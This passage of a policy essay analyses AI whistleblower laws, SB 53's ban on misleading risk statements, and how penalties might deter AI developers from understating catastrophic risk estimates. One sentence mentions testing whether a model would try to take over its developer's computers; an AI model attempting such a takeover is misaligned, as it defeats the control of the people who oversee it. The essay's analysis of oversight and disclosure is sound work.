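The public does not know how often employees used these provisions in 2026. Starting January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report containing only anonymized, aggregated information about the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed. The whistleblower reports themselves are exempt from California's public records law. The public may therefore learn how many employees came forward, but not which developers they complained about.

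### Is a complaint about "very low" protected?

Suppose one of the five assessors put the risk at 10 percent and knows that the company settled on 8 percent. The assessor considers the company's published sentence, "we assess the risk as very low", dishonest. The company has run every test in its framework and published every document the law requires, so that sentence is the only thing wrong.

If the assessor reports the sentence to the Attorney General, the report is probably protected. Under the false-statement ban, a misleading sentence in a risk assessment can break the law, and the assessor has good reason to think this one is misleading after seeing the company's own figure of about one chance in twelve. The assessor does not have to prove that a court would agree. Without the ban, the assessor would have had to argue that the sentence broke consumer or securities law, or that the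 model itself was dangerous enough to report.

The case is much weaker if the assessor knows only their own answer of 10 percent. "Very low" then shows that the company disagreed with one expert, which it is entitled to do. A developer that keeps its assessors from seeing each other's answers therefore makes it harder for them to find evidence of shading and weakens their protection if they report a suspicion.

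If the company had published 2 percent without calling it its best estimate, the assessor's protection would depend partly on whether an estimate inside the reasonable range can be misleading, which courts have not decided. While the law is unsettled, an employee can reasonably believe that it can. If courts decided that it can't, later assessors would find it hard to claim protection for reporting the same thing. They could still claim protection for reporting the danger itself, but only if it was specific and substantial. There is a good argument that an 8 percent chance of more than 50 deaths is substantial, but a tiny probability might not be, even if the company had understated it tenfold.

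The assessor could also complain to the manager who wrote the sentence. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a violation to someone who already knows about it, and a court would probably read SB 53 the same way. But neither law would protect the assessor for posting the 8 percent figure on social media.

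Whistleblowers may also face trade secret claims, since the best evidence may be a confidential file. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability under trade secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity would cover an assessor who reported a misleading statement, but not one who reported a danger that broke no law.

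### What the legislature removed

San Francisco Public Press compared versions of SB 53 and found that the legislature narrowed the bill's whistleblower protections between September 2 and September 5, 2025. Earlier drafts had covered employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among the amendments. The Public Press notes that the expert panel behind the report by Bommasani and colleagues had recommended protecting contractors and third parties too.

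The narrower definition disappointed early supporters. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers in the technology industry, called it "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that campaigns for transparency, said an employee would need a "crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage to qualify.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, replied that if it protected too many people, some would use the protections unfairly. He said the sponsors wanted to protect the public but also took seriously the companies' fears of losing trade secrets and being "dragged in public or in private". This reply is less persuasive because SB 53 protects only reports to officials and to people inside the company, not leaks to the press. The state must also strongly consider trade secrets before passing a report on.

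Business groups objected to the whistleblower chapter even in its narrower form. They argued that researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk and that existing law was enough. In their letter, they wrote that the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report dangers to public health. But the act covers only reports of shareholder fraud and a few related offenses, so it would not help an employee who warned only about a pandemic.

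Under SB 53, a covered employee who reports a violation, such as a misleading statement, does not have to show that anyone has been hurt or ever will be. The Public Press overstated a problem with the law when it wrote that it protects employees before any harm has occurred only if they predict a huge catastrophe. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" do require harm, but the definition of that term determines which employees are covered, not what they may report.

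Leaving contractors out of whistleblower protections makes false statements harder to detect. LawAI says AI companies frequently rely on contractors to attack their models and evaluate their safety, and these contractors may know that a published claim of "extensive testing" is untrue. Section 1102.5 does not cover them either, unless a court decides a contractor is legally an employee.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

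The push for AI whistleblower laws began largely with a dispute in 2024. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. He stood to lose about $1.7 million, according to Gantt's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*. William Saunders, another former researcher, later told a Senate committee that the agreement also barred people from revealing that they had signed it.

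OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements in May 2024, and said it would not take back vested equity. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. LawAI says the controversy helped convince lawmakers that new legislation was needed.

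Under SB 53, a developer may no longer make a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting to the Attorney General. It may still forbid staff to criticize it publicly, as long as the contract leaves the protected channels open. The law's definition of a covered employee also doesn't mention former employees, though people who have just left may be the most willing to talk.

Employees who hold equity have a reason to stay silent even without such a contract, because exposing a false statement may reduce the value of their shares.

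### The dismissals of 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR. The three alleged that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

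Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, that the company's handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). At the end of the month, 20 House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

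How SB 53 would apply depends on facts still in dispute. If OpenAI fired an employee for telling a manager about a suspected violation, it would need clear and convincing evidence of another reason. If it fired someone for giving information to an outside research group, SB 53 would probably not help, because the law does not list such groups as recipients. Safety researchers often share information with outside evaluators as part of their jobs, so the law may not protect the most natural way for them to raise a concern.

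Most dangers to individual children do not meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so an employee who raised them would need protection from another law. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of misconduct, which she denied (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

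Some insiders have gone public instead. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes reports that an Anthropic researcher's resignation over the dangers of AI was a major motivation for talks on a bipartisan Senate safety bill. In its suit against OpenAI, California's Attorney General quoted a warning by current and former employees about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Such warnings can influence politicians, but they do little to prove deception, because a general fear about AI does not show what a company believed about a particular statement.

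### New York, Congress and Europe

New York's RAISE Act had no whistleblower protections of its own when the legislature passed it in June 2025, and the 2026 amendment added none. The state relies on section 740 of its Labor Law, which it strengthened in 2022. Before then, the law protected employees only if they reported an actual violation that also endangered the public. Now they need only reasonably believe that there is a violation or a "substantial and specific danger". The section also covers former employees and independent contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out.

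The RAISE amendment still affects whistleblowers, because it changed what counts as a violation. Under the 2025 text, an employee who reported that the company had said something misleading in an interview would have needed grounds to think that the company knew the statement was misleading and that it concerned a required document. From January 2027, the employee will not need grounds to think either. New York generally expects employees to try to tell their employer before going to a public body, unless they reasonably believe that telling the employer would lead to evidence being destroyed. That exception could be important in a shading case, which may depend on a few messages.

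Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the US Senate in May 2025. The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors nationwide, including those who report to members of Congress. It would require reinstatement and double back pay for whistleblowers who win their cases, and no contract could waive the rights it grants. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says in its *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) that the bill already compares well with best practice but should be stronger.

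The bill would protect employees who report dangers far smaller than SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties. It would give less protection to an employee who reports only a dishonest statement, because it covers violations of federal law and failures to respond appropriately to a danger, and a breach of California's false-statement ban is neither. The assessor would have to argue that calling the risk "very low" also deceived investors or federal officials, or that the company was neglecting the risk.

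As of June 2026, the bill was still in the Senate committee that received it 13 months earlier, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

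The European Union's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders and job applicants, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation. People may go public if the authorities have failed to act or there is an imminent danger. But the directive covers only breaches of EU law. An employee could report a developer for giving the European Commission a misleading estimate in reply to a request, whereas publishing the same estimate in a blog post would not in itself break the AI Act.

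| Law | Who can report | Is a report that "very low" is dishonest protected? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for certain safety risks | Yes, with reasonable cause |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees | Yes, with reasonable cause |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, contractors | Yes, with a reasonable belief, once the RAISE Act is in force |
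| Federal bill (not law) | Current and former employees, contractors | Only if it also concerns a breach of federal law or a neglected danger |
| SEC whistleblower program | Any individual | Only if it concerns a possible breach of securities law |
| EU directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders and others | Only if it concerns a breach of EU law |

### Rewards and gag clauses at the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the only one of these authorities that pays whistleblowers. Since 2011, people who voluntarily give it original information can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected if their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The federal AI bill offers no awards, as the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains. AI employees can still use the SEC's program if a company has broken securities law.

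For an award to match the $1.7 million that Kokotajlo risked, the SEC would have to collect about $5.7 million if it paid 30 percent, or $17 million if it paid 10 percent. Sanctions of that size are common in large fraud cases. But the employee loses a job or equity immediately, and has to wait years for an award that may never come.

SEC Rule 21F-17 also prohibits impeding anyone from communicating with the agency about a possible violation, for example by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. In 2023, the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million over agreements that barred employees from sharing confidential information and denied departing staff their deferred pay unless they declared that they had filed no complaints. The rule applies to private companies too. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had violated the rule, and OpenAI said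 its policies protected employees' right to make such reports.

In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the SEC's whistleblower awards, protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees who report suspected shareholder fraud only to their managers, but mainly at listed companies. Anthropic's staff gained that protection when the company went public in November 2026.

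### Evidence from accounting fraud

No study has measured whether AI whistleblower laws make developers' statements more honest. The best evidence comes from accounting, where employees also know things that outsiders cannot see. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of the cases that did not come out through the companies' own management and boards, more than auditors (10 percent) or the SEC (7 percent).

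Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to expose fraud. In health care, where employees can often sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers, they exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. Of the employees whose names were public, 82 percent said that after speaking up they were fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities. The study covers only detected frauds, so it can't show how many employees knew of a fraud and kept quiet.

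Two later studies looked at whether whistleblowing prevents misreporting. Wilde (2017) studied complaints to the US Department of Labor from employees who said their companies had retaliated against them for reporting financial wrongdoing. After the complaints, those companies had fewer accounting irregularities and less aggressive tax practices than similar companies without complaints, and the improvement lasted at least two years. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, since an employee is most likely to complain when a company's conduct is unusually bad.

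Berger and Lee (2022) avoided that problem by studying a change in the law that companies did not choose. The Dodd-Frank awards should have mattered less to companies that already faced similar state laws, which let whistleblowers sue over frauds that harmed a state, including through losses on its pension fund's shares. After the awards were introduced, the likelihood of accounting fraud at other companies fell by 12 to 22 percent relative to companies already covered by such laws. This is fairly good evidence that paying whistleblowers deters fraud, though the two groups might have diverged even without the new law.

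These results probably apply better to a developer's false reports of fact than to shaded risk estimates. An employee who sees invented revenue knows that it is wrong, and auditors can later confirm it. But if the company publishes a risk estimate of 2 percent instead of 8 percent, an employee may believe the manager who says that experts disagree. A sincere whistleblower may still have nothing to show investigators unless someone wrote down the company's own estimate or the reason for changing it.

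The studies also tested a law that pays awards to whistleblowers. SB 53 pays none, and AI developers pay much of their staff's compensation in equity. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) found that companies granted more stock options to ordinary employees while they were misreporting their finances, and that the misreporting companies that granted the most options were less likely to face whistleblower complaints. These results do not prove that the companies granted the options to discourage whistleblowing. But an assessor whose shares would lose value if the 8 percent became public has a similar reason to keep quiet, and SB 53 offers no award to offset that loss.

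## Whether penalties deter lies, shading or speech itself

A developer that wants to understate a catastrophic risk can often do so without writing anything that a court could find false. A skeptic could therefore argue that the penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act will do little good:

1. A penalty deters only what someone can prove.
2. Nobody can prove that an estimate inside the reasonable range is false.
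3. Most statements about catastrophic risk are estimates of this kind.
4. So penalties leave most misreporting alone.

The argument describes a real weakness, but it applies much more to some companies than others, because the chance of proving that a company shaded its estimate depends largely on what its staff wrote down.

### What a lie costs

A company that cares only about money will lie if it expects the lie to gain it more than it loses. Its expected loss is the penalty multiplied by the chance that someone detects the lie and by the chance that the state can then prove it. If the penalty is SB 53's maximum of $1 million, the chance of detection is 20 percent and the chance of proof is 50 percent, the expected loss is $100,000.

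A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, which is $1 million in under 11 minutes and $100,000 in about one minute. Revenue is not profit, and the company gains only what the lie itself brings in, but that can still be far more than $100,000. If an honest report would delay a release and cost the company 1 percent of a week's revenue, the lie saves about $9.6 million in revenue, or 96 times the expected penalty of $100,000.

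If a court counted one repeated falsehood as three violations, the company could face penalties of up to $3 million in California and another $7 million in New York once the RAISE Act is in force. At the same odds, the expected loss would rise to $1 million. California could also seek a court order under the Unfair Competition Law. If the order delayed a release, it might cost the company more than the penalties.

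Investors can impose much larger losses by selling their shares, and they don't have to wait for the state to prove anything. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses an earlier estimate that companies lose about 25 percent of their stock market value when a fraud comes to light. That figure comes from financial fraud, where the lie was usually about the company's own results. A false statement about biological weapons might barely move the share price. But a fall of only 1 percent would cost the shareholders of a $500 billion company $5 billion. With a 20 percent chance of detection, the expected loss is $1 billion.

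Shareholders bear that loss, while executives decide what the company publishes. Shareholders can sue the managers on the company's behalf in a derivative suit. *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) explains that insurance often covers the managers' costs but not the consequences of dishonesty or intentional misconduct. The paper also cites a finding that more than 80 percent of settlements in such suits include changes to how the company is run, such as giving an independent director more power. An executive may fear these consequences, and the damage to their career, more than a fine that the company pays.

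### How many lies come to light

The 20 percent chance of detection is an assumption. The best evidence on how often companies get away with deception comes from the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had audited Enron, an energy company that fell apart in a fraud scandal in late 2001. About a fifth of large listed American companies had used Andersen. They all had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors searched them for similar fraud.

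Dyck and colleagues reasoned that this scrutiny exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. They compared Andersen's former clients with other companies, after checking that the two groups had previously been about equally prone to fraud. If, for example, frauds surfaced at 9 of every 100 former Andersen clients and 3 of every 100 other companies, normal scrutiny would catch at most a third of frauds.

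Their best estimate is about a third, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. Some of their measures of misconduct gave higher rates, up to 52 percent. All these figures are upper limits, because even the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds. The researchers conclude that about 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. They use "fraud" loosely, since the cases ended in settlements and no court established that anyone intended to deceive.

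The detection rate is probably lower for false statements about catastrophic risk. A company that invents revenue may eventually run out of cash, and auditors examine its books every year. But no event may ever expose a lie about a model's danger, and SB 53 does not require an independent audit. Some lies may still come out, since dozens of employees may know that a safety test never took place. One third is therefore a reasonable upper limit on the detection rate for lies about facts, and the rate for shading is probably much lower.

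Detecting more violations would not by itself make SB 53's penalty a strong deterrent. Even if a third of violations were detected, the expected loss from a single violation would rise only from $100,000 to about $167,000.

### Accusations that never reach a verdict

A company may also change its behavior because it fears an accusation, even one that nobody could prove. The D&O Diary's *Use of Optimistic Language in Public Disclosure Statements* (2012) describes research which found that companies that investors had sued generally used more optimistic language in their public statements than companies they had not sued. The researchers suggested that managers could reduce the risk of a suit by watching their tone. Optimistic statements seem to attract lawsuits even though they are hard to prove false. However, the most optimistic companies may also have disappointed investors the most, which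 could explain some of the pattern.

A company may pay to end a suit it could have won, because a trial is expensive and embarrassing. S&P paid $1.375 billion without a trial. Premise 1 is therefore too strong as a claim about the law in general.

It is closer to the truth for SB 53, because only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Private lawyers can profit from settling a weak case, but a state official has less to gain from one and may lose credibility by bringing it. Because the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, a company also has little reason to settle, except to keep its internal messages out of court. It may want to protect those messages most of all, so even a small case could worry a company that has shaded its estimates.

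### Proving belief, and narrowing the range

Premise 2 is correct if "false" means that the true risk was different. But the state may be able to prove that the fictional developer published a figure of 2 percent when its own estimate was 8 percent. In a civil case, the state generally has to show only that this is more likely than not. That would be enough if the company had called 2 percent its best estimate, and perhaps even if it had not.

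Better evidence can also shrink the reasonable range. Suppose the five assessors agree that there is a 40 percent chance of a serious attempt to cause a catastrophe with the model, and that only the model's filter could stop it. They disagree about how likely the filter is to fail. The most optimistic assessor says 5 percent, which gives a 2 percent chance of catastrophe (5 percent of 40 percent). The most pessimistic says 37.5 percent, which gives 15 percent. The company says 20 percent, which gives 8 percent.

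The company then hires outside experts to make 40 realistic attacks on the filter, and 8 succeed. The failure rate in the test is 20 percent, but with so few attacks the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 36 percent. The range for the chance of catastrophe narrows to about 4 to 14 percent, so the company can no longer defend an estimate of 2 percent. If the experts make 400 attacks and 80 succeed, the range narrows to between 6.5 and 9.7 percent, and the company can shade its 8 percent estimate down only to 6.5 percent.

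Tests can't do this for every danger. They can't establish the 40 percent chance of a serious attempt, because that depends on what people outside the company will do. No one can stage 400 realistic attempts by a model to take over its developer's computers and be sure that the model would behave the same way outside a test. A company that expects unwelcome results also has a reason not to commission the test, because a wide range leaves it freer to choose a convenient number.

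### How much of the evidence is opinion

Premise 3 is true of the statements most people remember, such as "the risk is very low", but less true of everything else developers publish. A system card is mostly test results, descriptions of safeguards and accounts of who did the testing. Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, the part of SB 53 that contains the ban, also requires large developers to summarize how far outside evaluators were involved and what else the developers did to follow their frameworks. Records can show whether these summaries are true.

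The main public accusations against OpenAI have also concerned facts and compliance, such as whether it monitored its experiments and applied the safeguards it had promised. This does not show that developers' estimates are honest, because critics choose accusations they can support, and an outsider who suspects shading usually has no evidence of it.

Accurate facts make shading less effective. If the developer's system card discloses that 8 of 40 attacks got past the filter, an expert reader will doubt an estimate of 2 percent. The ban can therefore limit shading even if no court punishes a company for shading. The effect is weaker for ordinary readers, who may look only at the conclusion. A company can also still choose which tests to describe in detail, as long as the omissions don't make the rest misleading.

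### Where a company would stop

A simple model shows when premise 4 holds. Suppose the fictional developer gains $10 million for every percentage point it takes off its published estimate, because a lower figure lets it release the model sooner with fewer safeguards. Publishing a figure below 2 percent again carries a 20 percent chance of detection and a 50 percent chance of proof. Suppose for now that nobody can prove anything against a figure of 2 percent or more. The table compares the $1 million penalty alone with total losses of $1 billion, which include investor suits, court orders and lost business.

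| Published estimate | Gain from understating | Expected loss from a $1 million penalty | Expected loss if the total is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 percent | None | None | None |
| 2 percent | $60 million | Almost none | Almost none |
| 0.1 percent | $79 million | $100,000 | $100 million |

If the company faces only the $1 million penalty, it does best by publishing 0.1 percent, so the penalty deters neither the lie nor the shading. If it could lose $1 billion, publishing 0.1 percent instead of 2 percent would bring in another $19 million but cost an expected $100 million, so the company would publish 2 percent.

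The ban would then have prevented an eightyfold understatement but left a fourfold one. That would still help, because a reader who sees 2 percent learns of a one-in-fifty chance of catastrophe, while many readers who see 0.1 percent, or one in a thousand, might stop worrying.

Larger penalties would not prevent the fourfold understatement, because with no chance of proof the expected penalty is zero whatever its size. Internal records could prevent it if they raised the combined chance of detection and proof above 6 percent. The expected loss from publishing 2 percent would then exceed the $60 million gain, and the company would do better to publish 8 percent. A 20 percent chance of detection and a 31 percent chance of proof would be enough. If there were only an even chance that courts would treat an estimate inside the range as misleading, the combined chance would have to exceed 12 percent.

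If the company risked losing only $1 million, records would not deter it, because even certain punishment would cost far less than the $60 million gain. Deterring shading therefore requires both a large potential loss and good evidence.

A company also can't be sure of the lowest figure a court would accept as reasonable. Suppose it thinks that minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 4 percent. If it publishes 2 percent, there is a two-thirds chance that the figure is too low, and its expected loss of about $67 million exceeds the $60 million it would gain. It does best by publishing 4 percent, which brings in $40 million at almost no risk. Uncertainty about the minimum deters some shading even when nobody can prove what the company believed.

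Accounting offers some evidence that legal risk affects judgments as well as statements of fact. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Securities Class Actions and Conditional Conservatism*, studied a 1999 court ruling that made it harder for shareholders to sue companies based in California and other western states. After the ruling, those companies' financial reporting became less conservative, meaning that they were less inclined to record bad news promptly while waiting for firmer evidence before recording good news. Accountants often have several defensible ways to record a likely loss, so the result suggests that companies choose differently among defensible options when legal risk changes. This counts directly against premise 4. The effect may be weaker for AI, because a company that understates a likely loss usually has to record it eventually, whereas a developer's estimate of catastrophic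 risk may never be tested against an outcome.

### The fear of speaking

An honest developer can't be sure where the range ends either. If it believed the risk was 2 percent, it might worry that a court would find this figure unreasonable, and so publish a higher one or none at all.

Soon after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary of the act, objected that the law's ban on false or misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Others replied that the act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith and requires companies to publish risk assessments. The commenter answered that even with compulsory reports, companies would probably be safer saying nothing in interviews and blog posts.

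The commenter was right about interviews. No law requires an executive to estimate the chance of a catastrophe on a podcast, so a lawyer can easily advise against it. If executives took that advice, the public would lose some of the bluntest warnings. However, SB 53's ban probably doesn't cover estimates about AI in general, so an executive could still give one with little legal risk under that law.

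Compulsory reporting is a better safeguard against silence in large developers' system cards, where the law does not let them stay silent. But the act sets no minimum level of detail and does not require a probability. It encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices but does not oblige them to. A company can therefore comply with a few cautious sentences. Smaller frontier developers need not publish a risk assessment, so compulsory reporting does nothing to prevent their silence.

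The good-faith exception should reassure a company that has checked its work, but the company would have to rely on it during an investigation or a trial, after paying its lawyers. A company might also misjudge the law. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* describes critics' claim that, under the vetoed bill SB 1047, developers could go to jail for mistakes in safety documents that they had to submit under penalty of perjury. Perjury requires a deliberate falsehood, so an honest mistake would not have qualified. But a company that believed the critics would still have had a reason to write as little as possible.

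Companies might also say less without the law. Anthropic argued that unless SB 53 passed, laboratories with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete, according to IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*. If every large developer must publish a risk assessment, a candid company loses less business to a silent one. But this benefit comes from the duty to publish, which the legislature could have imposed without the ban on false or misleading statements. The ban itself makes the compulsory reports more trustworthy.

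A nervous developer can't protect itself completely by exaggerating, since a company that believed the risk was 8 percent would also break the ban by announcing 40 percent. But an Attorney General is more likely to pursue a company for hiding a danger than for overstating one, and the harm from false reassurance is easier to explain to a judge. A cautious company may therefore lean slightly towards the high end of the range, though a phrase such as "some risk remains" would be safer than any number.

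### When lawsuits become easier or harder

Earnings forecasts offer the best evidence on whether legal risk makes companies say less. American companies can choose whether to forecast their profits, and investors often sue when a forecast turns out wrong. The findings conflict, and Schantl and Wagenhofer call the effect of litigation risk on disclosure "a contentious issue".

Being sued over disclosure seems to make companies more guarded. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2008) examined companies involved in 827 such suits between 1996 and 2005. Afterwards, they became less likely to issue forecasts or hold earnings calls. When they did make forecasts, they looked less far ahead, gave numbers less often and used wider ranges. Their forecasts were about as accurate as before, so they had not simply become worse at predicting.

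The study was not a randomized experiment. Investors tend to sue after a company has run into serious trouble, and that trouble could itself make managers more cautious. Lowry (2009), in *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'*, accepted that disclosure had fallen but was less sure what to conclude from that.

Changes in the law provide a better test, because an individual company can't choose them. In *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, Houston, Lin and colleagues studied the 1999 Ninth Circuit ruling that Chen and colleagues later used. The ruling required shareholders to plead facts suggesting that a company was "deliberately reckless", a tougher standard than other courts applied. The American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019) summarizes the results. The researchers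 matched 467 companies in the Ninth Circuit with 467 similar ones elsewhere and followed them for four years before and after the ruling.

Class actions fell by 50 percent more in the Ninth Circuit than in other regions. Companies there then said less, although they should have said more if the fear of lawsuits silences companies. Both groups had made about the same number of forecasts before the ruling, but three years later the Ninth Circuit companies averaged 2.5 a year and the others 3.5. After a 2007 Supreme Court decision largely reversed the change, the Ninth Circuit companies began to forecast more often. Houston and colleagues found the effect mostly in forecasts of bad news, probably because managers who fear a lawsuit warn investors early so that nobody can accuse them of hiding the problem.

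Bourveau and colleagues found the opposite effect for derivative suits. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states passed laws that required shareholders to ask a company's board for permission before bringing one. Boards usually refuse, since shareholders often want to sue the directors themselves. The number of suits fell by about a third, and companies in those states then disclosed more. On the main measures, they issued earnings forecasts about 12 percent more often and voluntary announcements of important events about 8 percent more often. They reported both good and bad news more often, and their forecasts became more precise.

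The increase was concentrated in industries with volatile sales or profits, and the researchers detected no significant change in steadier ones. They suggest that companies with uncertain prospects were the most afraid that an honest forecast would look misleading in hindsight. Frontier AI developers have extremely uncertain prospects, so this result supports the worry that penalties could discourage honest estimates.

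A later paper, *Shareholder litigation risk and the information environment* (2023), offers a way to reconcile these findings. Class actions are about what companies disclose, while derivative suits can concern many other kinds of wrongdoing and so affect how managers run the company. The researchers also measured information asymmetry, the gap between what well-informed and poorly informed traders know. When class actions became harder, companies made fewer disclosures, but the gap did not change significantly. When derivative suits became harder, companies made more disclosures, but the gap grew. The number of disclosures is therefore a poor guide to how much the public has learned. AI developers might likewise publish longer system cards without telling readers more about the danger.

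SB 53's ban concerns disclosure, so it seems closer to a class action than to a derivative suit. But the incentive that Houston and colleagues found depends on a company fearing trouble if it stays silent. Investors discover the bad news when the company reports its profits, the share price falls, and lawyers ask why nobody warned them. SB 53's ban never punishes silence, and a developer may release many dangerous models without a disaster that leads anyone to ask why it gave no warning. The ban therefore gives executives no comparable reason to volunteer an estimate of catastrophic risk. They are more likely to be guarded in statements the law doesn't require, as Rogers and Van Buskirk observed. A listed developer still has to consider how investors would react if it hid a danger and the news leaked.

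Research on the wording of company reports is also divided. *Shareholder Litigation Risk and Readability of Corporate Financial Disclosures* (2019), by Ganguly, Ganguly and colleagues, found that the 1999 ruling led companies in the Ninth Circuit to write more readable reports, which suggests that fear of lawsuits had made the reports harder to read. An older paper, also titled *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007), looked only at the warnings that accompany forecasts. It found that companies at greater risk of a suit gave more warnings and wrote them more readably, and did not remove them when the risk fell. Since the law protects companies that give meaningful warnings, a company has a reason to write these clearly even if the rest of its report is obscure. SB 53 offers no specific protection for warnings, though a clear account of an estimate's weaknesses would help show that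 the estimate was reasonable.

### Vagueness as a substitute for lying

A company that is afraid to lie but unwilling to be frank can use vague words. In Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters' *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* (2010), volunteers played an investment game in pairs. One player, the leader, knew whether a joint investment had a low, intermediate or high value, decided whether to contribute, and sent the other player a message about the value. When the value was intermediate, both players did better if both contributed, but the second player did best by letting the leader contribute alone, so the leader had a reason to hide the truth.

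The rules allowed lying. When leaders had to name a single value, they named a false one in about 72 percent of the intermediate cases. In another version, where they could also leave the message blank or name several values, they named a single false value in about 32 percent of the intermediate cases, and in another 30 percent they left the message blank or wrote "intermediate or high".

When the leader had contributed, second players contributed 87 percent of the time after the message "high", 79 percent after a blank message and 71 percent after "intermediate or high". These differences were not statistically significant, even though vague messages should have made second players suspicious, because leaders usually announced a high value plainly when it was true.

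Nobody punished liars in this experiment, so many leaders seem to have preferred vagueness simply because they disliked lying. A legal penalty would give an AI developer another reason to choose vagueness over lying. The comparison is imperfect because the leaders' lies could benefit both players, which made them easier to justify than a lie about a danger to the public. The volunteers also earned an average of only about €13.55, while a developer may have millions of dollars at stake.

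A second experiment made lying impossible, as a perfectly enforced ban on falsehoods would. In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) divided 158 volunteers into senders and receivers. In each of 15 rounds, a sender saw a number from 0 to 5 and the receiver had to guess it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. One group of senders could send any range that contained the true number, and the other could send only the exact number. Both groups could also say nothing.

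Senders who could be vague typically gave a range from the true number up to 5. A sender with a 2 would say "2 to 5". A skeptical receiver would guess 2, realizing that a sender with a higher number would have said so. A naive receiver would guess 3.5, the middle of the range. The researchers classed 43 percent of the receivers as naive. The senders had systematically misled these people without lying.

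The fictional developer could do the same by announcing that it puts the risk "below 10 percent". This is true, since its own estimate is 8 percent, but a naive reader might assume about 5 percent. The ban could still apply if a court found the phrase misleading, but that would be hard to show because the range includes the company's real estimate and many readers would interpret it correctly. Real readers of a system card can consult experts, who may warn them about the wording, but they don't get the 15 rounds of practice with immediate feedback that helped the volunteers become less naive.

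Senders who could be vague disclosed something 75 percent of the time, compared with 51.5 percent for those who had to give exact numbers. The naive receivers still made smaller errors when exact numbers were required, because silence misled them less than ranges did. Across all receivers and senders, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, but it was statistically significant when the researchers counted only senders who had followed the most profitable strategy. A large AI developer probably resembles those senders, since it can pay lawyers and communications staff to choose its words. But SB 53 does not let a developer answer a demand for a risk assessment with silence, as those senders could, which strengthens the case for requiring precision.

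## Rules that could reach shaded estimates, and the limits on them

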